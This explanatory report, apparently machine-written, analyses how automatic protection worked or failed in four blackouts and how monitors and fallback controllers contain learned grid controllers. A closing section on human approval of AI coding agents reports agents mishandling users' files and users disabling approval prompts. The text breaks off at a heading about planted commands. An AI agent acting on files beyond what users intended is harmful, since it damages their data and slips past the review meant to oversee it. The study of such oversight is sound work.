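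When NERC issued its May alert, it was proposing to register sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts. By August, the draft thresholds had risen to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. Forty sites of 40 megawatts each would fall below the new size threshold, but together they could remove 1,600 megawatts, more than the grid lost in July 2024.

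## Blackouts in which automatic actions failed or did harm

Relays worked correctly in Virginia in July 2026, and the grid stayed up. A relay in Ohio also worked as designed on 14 August 2003, but about seven minutes later tens of millions of people had no electricity. Investigators have reconstructed that blackout and three later ones, in the US Southwest, Chile and the Iberian Peninsula, device by device, often timing events to a fraction of a second. Some of the equipment malfunctioned, but much of it operated as its owners had set it to.

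### Overloaded lines in Ohio, 2003

Transmission lines in northeast Ohio began to fail at 3:05 p.m., partly because nobody had trimmed the trees beneath them enough. Each failure moved power onto the remaining lines. By 4:05 the 345-kilovolt Sammis–Star line was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the voltage on it was low.

A typical line relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 percent of the line and trips at once. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and trips after a longer delay, as a backup for other relays. To detect such distant faults, zone 3 must respond to a higher apparent impedance (voltage divided by current), so its trip threshold is closer to the readings that heavy load produces.

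At 4:05:57 the reading on the Sammis–Star line fell into zone 3, and the relay tripped the line although there was no fault. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". The trip cut the 345-kilovolt route from southeastern Ohio to the north of the state.

For three minutes, the grid stabilized after each further loss. At 4:08:59 and 4:09:06, zone 3 relays helped trip two more 345-kilovolt lines, and large power swings began. By 4:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had disconnected. The Task Force found that zone 3 trips made the cascade spread faster and left operators less time to recognize it.

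The overload was real, so leaving Sammis–Star in service would have carried its own risk. Northern Ohio had no automatic way to reduce the load. The Task Force's modelling indicated that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage might have disconnected enough customers there by 4:09:06 to reduce or remove the overloads that followed. Further away, automatic line trips limited the damage by separating the unstable area from the rest of the eastern grid, and fast load shedding helped keep most of New England supplied.

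### Two schemes in southern California, 2011

On 8 September 2011 a 500-kilovolt line bringing power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped, as it had several times before without serious consequences. Within eleven minutes, 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico lost power. FERC and NERC (2012) traced the sequence in a joint report.

With the Arizona line gone, San Diego depended increasingly on five 230-kilovolt lines from the north. A separation scheme at the San Onofre nuclear power station would open all five if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes.

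| Time (p.m.) | Event | Current on the five lines |
|---|---|---|
| 3:28:17 | Two overloaded transformers trip in the Imperial Irrigation District, east of San Diego | About 6,700 A |
| 3:32:10 | A third transformer trips there | Up to 7,800 A, then 7,200 A |
| 3:35:40–3:37:42 | More transformers and a power station trip around Yuma, Arizona | 7,800 A |
| 3:37:55 | Another line trips, so southern Imperial draws all its outside power through San Diego | 8,400 A |
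| 3:37:58 | A RAS disconnects 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 A |
| 3:38:02 | The same RAS opens the S Line, which connects San Diego to Imperial | 8,700 A |
| 3:38:21 | The separation scheme opens all five lines | 0 |
| 3:38:38 | San Diego, northern Baja California and Yuma are dark | |

The S Line RAS was meant to protect a transformer in Imperial from overload. When the RAS acted, the transformer was carrying 38 percent of its normal rating, and the transformer's overload relay would not have tripped below 178 percent. The RAS disconnected generators that were helping to supply San Diego, so the city drew even more power over the five lines.

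The RAS made things worse by disconnecting the generators. In the investigators' simulation, opening the S Line without disconnecting them would have reduced the current to about 7,730 amperes. Imperial would still have gone dark, but San Diego would probably have survived. Switching the RAS off altogether would not have worked, because Imperial would have kept drawing power through San Diego and the current would have stayed above 8,000 amperes.

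No one had studied the two schemes together. Imperial supplied the RAS settings without checking them against its own transformer protection. WECC classed the RAS as a local scheme, which exempted it from periodic assessment. Southern California Edison classed the separation scheme as a "Safety Net" for extreme events and believed it needed no study. On 1 October, three weeks after the blackout, WECC changed its definition to include both classes. A later simulation showed that a false operation of the separation scheme could have blacked out San Diego on an otherwise normal day whenever demand there exceeded 3,500 megawatts, as it did for 851 hours in 2010.

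Operators did not know how close the separation scheme was to acting. California's grid operator thought it had 30 minutes to relieve the five lines and called on power stations that took 10 to 20 minutes to start. San Diego's utility could have disconnected customers using about 240 megawatts within two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. Since 8,000 amperes corresponded to about 3,100 megawatts, disconnecting them would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amperes. That would have kept the current below the threshold at 3:37:55, but would have been slightly too little once the RAS had disconnected the generators.

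Relay settings had also shortened the time available. Imperial had set the first two transformers to trip at 127 percent of their normal rating, and they were at 130 percent as soon as the Arizona line tripped. The third transformer lasted about four minutes longer only because someone had mistakenly set its relay to 207 percent instead of 120. Imperial later corrected the setting, and FERC and NERC pointed out that the correction made a future cascade more likely.

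Load shedding could not prevent a blackout in the area after it was cut off from the rest of the grid. In Baja California, relays disconnected customers using 512 megawatts, but generators supplying about 590 megawatts tripped at almost the same time, so the shortage there grew.

### A communications repair in Chile, 2025

Chile's main grid runs about 3,100 kilometres from north to south at a nominal 50 hertz. On the afternoon of 25 February 2025, solar and wind plants in the north were sending power to cities further south. According to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a presentation from the national grid coordinator (Velar, 2025), one 500-kilovolt line with two circuits was carrying about 1,800 megawatts, 90 percent of its capacity.

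Two sets of differential relays protected each circuit. These relays compare the currents at the two ends of a line, which requires a communication channel and precise timing. In the first set, the main communications module had failed and the differential function was inactive. The second set was working normally over a backup channel.

At 3:15:41 p.m., during an attempt to restore the failed channel, the first set's relays resynchronized and tripped both circuits. Nothing was wrong with the line, according to Chile's official fault report, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025). When the report came out three weeks later, Interchile, which owns the line, had not established why the relays tripped.

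A small timing error can make resynchronization dangerous. Suppose both ends of a line carry 1,000 amperes, but the relay compares one measurement with another taken 5 milliseconds later, which is a quarter of a cycle on a 50-hertz grid. The relay then calculates a difference of about 1,400 amperes between two equal currents, and a difference that large normally means a short circuit.

The working second set could not prevent the trip because either set could open the breakers on its own (a one-of-two arrangement). Requiring both sets to agree would have prevented this trip, but would also have disabled differential protection while the first set was out of service. Blocking the first set's trip signal until engineers had confirmed its readings were correct would have been a simpler precaution.

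The next few seconds went as follows:

1. The power moved to a weaker 220-kilovolt route alongside the 500-kilovolt line and began to swing violently.
2. After 1.3 seconds, one end of one 500-kilovolt circuit reconnected automatically. The other end was still open, so no power could flow.
3. Relays opened the 220-kilovolt route. About 1.6 seconds after the first trip, the grid had split into a northern part with too much generation and a southern part with too little.
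4. The southern part collapsed four to five seconds after the split.

The northern part lasted about four minutes. Automatic schemes disconnected some of its surplus generation and steadied it for a while. Velar attributes its collapse to low frequency, while the official report attributes it to high voltage, which disconnected generators and customers one after another. Both may be right, since Velar also describes generators tripping on high voltage, and losing them would have lowered the frequency.

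The southern part held about 70 percent of the system, or roughly 7,700 megawatts if that share refers to demand. The split cut off some 2,100 megawatts of imports, about 27 percent of what the south needed. In addition, 1,450 megawatts of generation in the south disconnected earlier than expected, which raised the shortfall to about 46 percent. Frequency paused at 48.5 hertz, then fell by about 0.3 hertz per second. Just over three seconds later it reached 47.5 hertz, where Chile's grid code allows generators to disconnect, and the south lost the rest of its supply.

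### Why a solar feeder sheds less than planned

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) should have narrowed this gap, but it partly failed. Velar attributes the failure to small generators on local networks. *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2,200 megawatts of solar generation of this kind was present.

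UFLS relays usually open a feeder, the local line that supplies a group of streets or businesses. If customers on the feeder use L megawatts and solar panels there produce S megawatts, the grid supplies L − S megawatts, and opening the feeder relieves the grid of only that amount. The table shows a hypothetical feeder with a constant demand of 10 megawatts.

| Conditions | Local solar output | Relief from opening the feeder |
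|---|---|---|
| Night | 0 MW | 10 MW |
| Cloudy afternoon | 3 MW | 7 MW |
| Sunny afternoon | 6 MW | 4 MW |
| Very sunny afternoon, after more panels are installed | 12 MW | −2 MW |

In the last row, the feeder is exporting power, so opening it deepens the shortage. If a scheme opened 100 feeders like the one in the third row to shed 1,000 megawatts, it would relieve the grid by only 400 megawatts, and customers on all 100 feeders would lose power. The scheme would have to open 250 feeders to get the planned relief.

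Solar units can also disconnect by themselves when frequency or voltage moves outside their set limits. If that happens on a feeder still in service, the grid must supply the 6 megawatts they were producing, which cancels the relief from opening one and a half other feeders.

A relay that also measured the direction of flow would help with the first problem, because it could skip any feeder that was exporting power. A larger solar plant with its own breaker could also stay connected while its neighbours' supply was cut. The second problem depends on the solar units' settings. After the blackout, Chile's coordinator told the units' owners to check those settings against the grid code and asked for data on how the units were connected to the load-shedding scheme.

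Velar and colleagues simulated the blackout twice. One simulation reproduced the actual sequence, including the early trips, and matched recordings from the grid. In the other, every generator complied with the grid code and every load-shedding and generator-shedding scheme worked. The grid still split in two, but it probably would not have collapsed. Velar reports that researchers at Chilean universities reached a similar conclusion with their own simulations.

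These results are good evidence that the first trip did not make a national blackout inevitable. They don't show which correction mattered most, because the second simulation applied all of them together. Employees of the coordinator that oversees the grid wrote the analysis, which shifts attention towards the companies that own the equipment. But the coordinator also started reviewing its own methods for designing load shedding and remedial action schemes, and ordered changes to make the communication channels more independent of each other.

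Some recovery equipment also failed. Several power stations that can start without outside supply could not synchronize with the grid, and one of the largest transmission companies lost its control system for three hours. Restoring 90 percent of regulated demand took nine hours.

### High voltage in Spain and Portugal, 2025

Two months later, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in the first European blackout caused by excessively high voltage. ENTSO-E convened a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026.

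Voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 on the morning of 28 April. Around noon, power also began to swing back and forth between regions of the grid. Spanish and French operators switched extra lines into service and reduced exports to France. These steps calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Even so, voltage was still below 420 kilovolts at 12:32, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, and Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts.

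The timeline combines that account with ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) and an early ENTSO-E chronology quoted in *2025-April-28*, a university blog post.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants producing 208 MW disconnect; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer in Granada that is delivering 355 MW |
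| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz producing about 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces, producing about 928 MW, disconnect |
| 12:33:18–12:33:21 | Frequency falls to 48.0 Hz, and automatic load shedding operates |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses |

Each loss of generation made the next more likely. Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, which held voltage down. When they disconnected, the surplus of reactive power grew, voltage rose and protection systems disconnected more plants. Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal lost all 5,900 megawatts, according to Digital Substation.

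Several controls that should have limited the voltage rise were weak. Spanish wind and solar plants had to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Suppose a plant absorbs one megavar (a unit of reactive power) for every five megawatts it produces. If it cuts its output from 500 to 300 megawatts, perhaps because the market price has changed, it absorbs 60 megavars instead of 100, which pushes voltage up even if it is already too high. Conventional power stations had to help control voltage, but the rules did not specify how quickly they should respond, and some absorbed less reactive power than required.

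Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that protection could disconnect generators at 435 or 440 kilovolts. The highest voltage operators were allowed to run at was therefore at most 5 kilovolts below a level that could disconnect generators. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kilovolts, and no generators disconnected there until after the third large loss in Spain.

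Some equipment did not keep to even this narrow margin. When the Granada transformer tripped, voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, 17 below the Spanish limit, though voltage on the power plants' side may have been higher. In a briefing on its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's panel reported that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. It also criticized voltage control in some of the local networks behind the plants' connection points. Rooftop solar units smaller than 1 megawatt also disconnected.

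Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These large coils absorb reactive power when connected to the grid. At 12:32, about 58 percent of their total capacity was in service. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had disconnected some earlier, when the oscillations briefly pulled voltage down. Frequency began its steep fall only 21 seconds after the Granada trip, which left operators too little time to assess the problem and connect the rest.

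Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, says that its reactors worked correctly but could not make up for generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. This is a fair technical point, because reactors adjust voltage in steps, whereas a generator can vary its absorption continuously. However, Red Eléctrica is also blaming other companies. ENTSO-E's panel lists both the hand-switched reactors and the ineffective generators among the causes, and says that no single cause explains the blackout.

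Red Eléctrica also denies that the grid had too little inertia, saying it had more than ENTSO-E recommends. The order of events supports this, since generators were disconnecting because of high voltage before frequency fell sharply. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency but would not have removed any of the surplus reactive power.

### Whether load shedding raised the voltage further

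The defence plans of both countries shed load automatically, disconnecting pumps at hydroelectric plants, then ordinary customers, and in Portugal industrial sites too. ENTSO-E's panel says that the plans could not stop the collapse because overvoltage caused it, which is a weaker claim than saying the plans made it worse.

Load shedding did not start the cascade. An extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) places it after the loss of generation, when more than 2,000 megawatts had already disconnected. It is less clear whether load shedding added to the overvoltage. The panel's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by "load & generators" during the collapse. This fits the usual effect of load shedding, which removes motors that absorb reactive power and leaves lines more lightly loaded.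 But the diagram does not separate customers disconnected by the defence plans from those disconnected for other reasons, and it does not give the size of the loss.

Load shedding most likely raised voltage somewhat in a collapse that was already far advanced. Suppose relays disconnect 1,000 megawatts of customers who were absorbing 200 megavars. This reduces the shortage of generation by 1,000 megawatts, as intended, but adds 200 megavars to the surplus of reactive power. If the higher voltage then trips a 1,000-megawatt power station, the lost generation cancels the benefit of the shedding. Withholding the shedding would have been no better, because frequency was falling. The defence plans needed a second fast action to lower the voltage, and the panel recommends modernizing them to deal with rapid voltage changes.

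The time threshold in European rules for classifying incidents was also too long for this event. Voltage in Spain exceeded 440 kilovolts, or 110 percent of its nominal level, for 16 seconds. The rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the rise that led to the blackout did not qualify.

### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these blackouts fall into five kinds, which call for different checks.

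| Failure | Clearest example | Check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trigger | Ohio: heavy load produced the reading of a distant fault | Try the setting against extreme load with no fault |
| Interaction | California: one scheme increased the current that triggered another | Simulate the schemes together |
| Outdated assumption | Chile: load shedding relied on feeders that now also carried solar output | Measure the net flow on each feeder at different hours and seasons |
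| Event outside the design list | Iberia: a fast cascade of overvoltage trips | Look for dangerous conditions without assuming a particular first event |
| Needed action left manual | Iberia: operators had to connect reactors by hand | Compare switching time with the time until generators trip |

A trigger can be wrong and still pass every functional test. If an engineer had fed the Sammis–Star relay in Ohio that afternoon's current and voltage, it would have tripped, exactly as its settings required. The measurements were accurate, but the relay's rule misclassified them, so a better threshold might have helped. Chile's false trip is another case of a wrong trigger, but the cause was different. The relays responded to a fault that did not exist, and nobody has blamed the line's settings. The remedy there lay in how people carried out the repair.

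Interactions are hard to find because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten schemes form 45 pairs, and 100 schemes form 4,950. The order in which two schemes act can also matter, which doubles the number of cases even before counting groups of three. Engineers can rule out most pairs because the schemes are far apart or respond to unrelated conditions, but only if they know about every scheme and what it does. In 2011, the western classifications kept two important schemes out of the usual review.

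Load shedding can also interact with ordinary relays. IEUASD, at the Autonomous University of Santo Domingo, found that load shedding and line relays together drove frequency up to 61.64 hertz on the Dominican Republic's 60-hertz grid during a blackout in November 2025. Solar plants then disconnected, and frequency fell to 59.36 hertz. The university's account of a February 2026 blackout there describes a similar overshoot and again ends with the loss of solar plants, along with some thermal units. The harm from excessive shedding is much clearer here than in Spain, because the frequency record shows the rise before the solar plants tripped.

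Regular reviews are the obvious way to catch outdated assumptions, provided that reviewers consider why a scheme exists. Changes to the network had dealt with both original purposes of the S Line RAS before 2011, but a review that checked only whether the RAS still met its settings would have approved it. Local solar output can also grow enough between five-yearly reviews to make a load-shedding plan outdated.

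When a blackout results from an event that the grid was not designed to withstand, the grid's owner can say that the standards did not require protection against it. Red Eléctrica accurately describes the Iberian blackout as a convergence of factors beyond the N-1 criterion, but several of the weaknesses were visible in advance. Anyone could have compared the 435-kilovolt operating limit with the voltages at which generators might disconnect. Spain also had no response to rising voltage that was as fast and general as UFLS, which covered shortages from any cause.

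Manual switching of reactors looks like the easiest of these failures to correct, since a relay could connect them within a fraction of a second. The relay would need careful settings, though. Shortly before the blackout, voltage was swinging low enough for operators to disconnect reactors, and a relay that reconnected them at each brief peak might have deepened the next dip. A delay of a few seconds would filter out such swings and still leave time to act within the 21 seconds after the Granada trip. In Ohio and California the missing action was to disconnect customers, which is harder to automate because a mistake cuts off people who had a working supply, whereas a reactor connected by mistake lowers the voltage until someone disconnects it.

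## Learned controllers that act inside fixed limits

Unlike the relays and schemes in these blackouts, which carried out responses that engineers had chosen beforehand, a learned controller selects its own response based on its training. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions in a simulator and gets higher scores for better results. It may perform better than a fixed rule, but engineers cannot work out what it will do in every situation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained to control voltage, and even that small network has nearly 200,000 adjustable numbers.

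Penalizing unsafe actions during training helps but does not guarantee safety. According to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), a small penalty may leave voltage violations in place, while a very large one may make the controller too cautious. A second learned controller is a poor backup because learned components often share design faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Engineers can instead leave the learned controller unverified and surround it with simpler equipment that they can check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach, called runtime assurance, particularly while realistic learned systems cannot be fully verified.

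### The Simplex design and the recoverability condition

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

- The learned controller proposes an action.
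- A monitor tests the proposal before it takes effect.
- A simple fallback controller takes over if the proposal fails the test.

The monitor has to check both that the grid is within its limits and that its state is recoverable. A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system within its limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall is undamaged, but its state is not recoverable because it cannot brake in time. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the recoverable states as a smaller region inside the safe one.

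Damare and colleagues define the test over one control period, the time between two decisions. An action passes only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Every state that the action could produce during the period is within the limits.
2. Every state that it could produce by the end of the period is recoverable.

The period must include any delay in measuring the grid and handing over control. If the handover takes three periods, the monitor must look at least three periods ahead.

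The safety proof assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state and, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, that the monitor and the fallback work correctly. If an action passes the monitor's check, the system will still be recoverable at the next decision. If an action fails, the fallback takes over while the system is recoverable and can keep it within the limits. The proof therefore holds however badly the learned controller chooses.

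### A frequency example

Suppose, for example, that a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds suddenly loses 10 percent of its generation, so its frequency falls by 0.75 Hz per second. Every 0.1 second, a learned controller decides whether to disconnect customers or wait for other equipment to respond. Frequency must not fall below 59.0 Hz. The fallback is a relay scheme that disconnects 10 percent of load, which stops the fall but takes 0.3 seconds.

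Frequency drops another 0.225 Hz while the fallback operates, so the grid is recoverable only at 59.225 Hz or above. The table shows what happens if the learned controller keeps proposing to wait.

| Frequency now | Frequency after waiting 0.1 s | Lowest frequency if the fallback starts then | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.425 Hz | 59.350 Hz | 59.125 Hz | Allows the wait |
| 59.350 Hz | 59.275 Hz | 59.050 Hz | Allows the wait |
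| 59.275 Hz | 59.200 Hz | 58.975 Hz | Starts the fallback now |

The fallback starts at 59.275 Hz, and the fall stops at 59.05 Hz. A monitor that checked only whether frequency would still be above 59.0 Hz after the next 0.1 second would let the fallback wait until 59.05 Hz. That would be too late, and frequency would fall to 58.825 Hz.

The recoverable region depends on the model of the grid. With half the inertia, frequency would fall at 1.5 Hz per second. A monitor still set to H = 4 would allow the wait at 59.35 Hz and start the fallback at 59.20 Hz, and frequency would drop to 58.75 Hz. The monitor could measure the rate of fall instead, but very short measurements can be wrong, as they were for the solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire.

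The fallback also has to be strong enough to stop the frequency from falling. If the shortage were 12 percent and nothing else responded, disconnecting 10 percent of load would only slow the fall, so the fallback could not recover the system from any frequency. A second generator failure during the 0.3-second delay could have the same effect. The proof therefore covers only the disturbances that engineers included in the model, much as a RAS covers only the contingencies it was designed for.

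Real designs must meet several limits at once. The load-shedding method in *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) keeps the lowest frequency at or above 58 Hz and requires the frequency to settle between 59.5 and 60.7 Hz. A fallback that disconnected far too much load could meet the first limit but cause the frequency to settle above 60.7 Hz.

### Voltage control in a simulated microgrid

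Damare and colleagues tested Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small power grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts its output in proportion to the deviation it measures. Voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 0.48 kilovolts, so the upper limit was 0.4944 kilovolts.

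To find the recoverable states, they used a barrier certificate, a function h that is positive only where the droop controller provably keeps voltage within the limits. At each step the monitor predicts h one period ahead. It allows action u in state x only if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) > 0

where ĥ is the predicted value and λ is the largest possible error in the prediction. The state must also be far enough inside its permitted range that it cannot leave within one period, because the error bound holds only inside that range.

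The neural network brought voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on which equipment was connected. The droop controller took 102 to 116 milliseconds, and its remaining error was about four times as large. The monitor never had to intervene in these runs.

In a harder test, a dummy controller kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor handed control to the fallback at 0.4921 kilovolts, after 127.4 steps. Without the handover, the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2 steps, about 9 milliseconds later at 3.2 milliseconds per step. The late handover is good because intervening much earlier would often lose the learned controller's better performance. The engineers also searched for inputs that would make the network propose unsafe actions. At most 0.008 percent of attempts succeeded, and the fallback took over in time.

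The neural network ran on a computer off site, and each exchange with the simulator took 4.34 milliseconds, so the network's actions arrived one step late. The monitor ran inside the simulator and could test each late action against the current state, so the delay should have reduced performance but not safety. If the monitor had also been off site, its delay would have used up part of the 9 milliseconds.

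The proof applies to a set of equations, which the engineers compared with the more detailed simulator they used for the tests. The voltages from the two differed by at most 0.21 percent, less than half the 0.46 percent margin at which the monitor switched. That is reassuring, but the simulator is also a model, and a real microgrid might differ from both in the same way.

A monitor that rarely intervenes also creates a maintenance problem. The fallback never took control in the ordinary runs, so nobody would have noticed if it were broken. Like a stuck relay timer, this is a hidden failure, and owners would need to test the handover deliberately to find it.

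Some designs do not require engineers to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related approach where the system keeps computing safe trajectories and can return to the latest one at any time. On a grid, the monitor might keep a checked plan for the next ten seconds and reject any action that would leave it without one. Checking during operation allows more capable fallbacks, but the computer must check each plan before the deadline.

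### Shields that replace a single action

A shield also tests each action before it takes effect, but it replaces only the action that fails. The learned controller stays in control and proposes the next action. In Simplex, the fallback keeps control until conditions are safe enough to return it. The method of Damare and colleagues returns control only when another handover is unlikely for several steps, which prevents repeated switching between the two controllers.

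Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any power line would exceed its limit. Malik did 20 runs on a small test grid, Case14, and removed a line at the start of each. A run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
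|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled survival, but average peak loading still exceeded the limit it was meant to enforce, probably because losing a line can overload its neighbours before the controller acts. The controller could only disconnect one line or do nothing, and sometimes neither would have removed the overload. Checking one step ahead also does not ensure that a safe action will exist at the step after that. Malik suggests predicting several steps ahead.

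The two-level controller did best and hardly needed the shield. Malik reports no outage test of that controller without a shield, so it is unclear how much the shield contributed. On a larger grid, a learned controller with no shield also survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 88 percent, compared with 87 percent for the shielded two-level controller. Malik's paper is an unfinished draft that contains placeholder figures and describes in two different ways how the shield replaces a blocked action, so its exact numbers deserve little weight.

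Simplex and shields both need accurate models, but for different tasks. Simplex needs one to determine which states are recoverable, usually before the system enters service, and then to predict one period ahead. If the calculated recoverable region is too large, the fallback will start too late even when it works perfectly. A one-step shield does not need that region, but it must predict the effect of every proposed action and every replacement. Malik's shield used the simulator's own model of the grid, which made its predictions unusually reliable. Malik acknowledges that a shield on a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for that model or cautious approximations.

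The two methods can also work together. A shield that applied the recoverability test to both the original proposal and each replacement action would give much the same protection as Simplex while returning control to the learned controller sooner.

### What other recent experiments measured

*PowerZooJax* (2026) includes a voltage test in which six controllers reduce or shift customers' demand. Voltage should stay within 6 percent of normal, and at each step the benchmark counts the buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect) outside that range. The baselines are no control and a droop rule under which each load responds only to the voltage at its own bus. The task is hard for learning methods that must respect a safety limit, because the controllers have to keep the whole network within range through separate local actions, each of which also changes voltage elsewhere.

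Each step in that test represents half an hour, so an operator could review each decision. The test therefore measures how well a controller chooses, not whether it can act faster than a person.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that, on a 36-bus test system, the voltage violation ratio rose above 0.3 on some days without control but stayed near zero on the great majority of days with the learned method. However, the comparison used 28 days a month from the weeks in which the learned method had performed best. A fairer comparison would have used randomly chosen days and a droop controller as the baseline instead of no control.

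Shedding load in an emergency is a different task for a learned controller. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests for learned grid controllers, treats any failure to meet demand as a violation and ends the run. This rewards a controller for avoiding load shedding but does not test whether it can choose the right amount once shedding is necessary. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) comes closer to testing emergency load shedding. It combines a learned controller with safety checks that use the predicted lowest frequency and the threshold for under-frequency load shedding (UFLS).

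### Current use and official advice

Damare and colleagues, Malik and *PowerZooJax* all tested their controllers on simulated grids. Grid organisations mostly describe uses that leave the final action to people or conventional equipment. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a source of forecasts and real-time recommendations for operators. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time and speed up studies of new grid connections.

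Protection engineers are also interested in using AI to detect power system problems. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from PES PSRC, a committee of relay engineers, lists two such uses as still emerging. One uses a neural network to detect high-impedance faults, which are hard to tell apart from normal load. The other detects slowly developing voltage instability early.

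NERC's binding cybersecurity standards offer little guidance on this. According to a commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, almost all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Other grid rules could still apply, such as PRC-012-2, which requires review of most changes to a RAS's logic. If a RAS contained a neural network, its owner and the reliability coordinator would have to decide whether each retraining was a functional change that needed new approval, even though the Simplex proof would still hold because it does not depend on the network.

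More direct advice comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes. The guidance is voluntary. It advises owners to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop
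- provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds at which non-AI systems take over
- test AI away from live equipment first
- compare false alarms with the number of real problems

CISA and its partners also say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions for such equipment. They do not rule out all AI near the controls, and some modern industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state.

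The advice about returning to conventional automation fits Simplex well, but the guidance leaves owners to choose the thresholds. A threshold based on poor results could trigger the fallback too late. In the frequency example, the fallback had to start while frequency was still more than 0.2 Hz above the limit, before anything had visibly gone wrong.

Keeping a human in the loop is practical for half-hourly decisions about demand, but not for an inverter that acts every 3.2 milliseconds. For the inverter, people can approve the limits, the monitor and the fallback in advance, and investigate afterwards why the fallback took over. CISA and its partners warn that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them.

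## What human approval of fast AI agents catches

Many AI agents pause before a consequential action and ask a person to approve it. The pause gives the person time to answer, but someone who answers hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may stop noticing the dangerous ones.

### Approval rates in a coding agent

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that edits software and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of its requests to take single actions. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents.

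An approval rate does not measure accuracy. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of the requests. Two reviewers who each reject 30 would both approve 97 percent, even if one always rejects the dangerous request and the other chooses at random, with a 3 percent chance of rejecting it. The figure for plans is just as ambiguous, because a developer may reject a safe plan to get a different design. It does suggest that users read plans closely enough to object to them.

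Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

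### A test with planted commands

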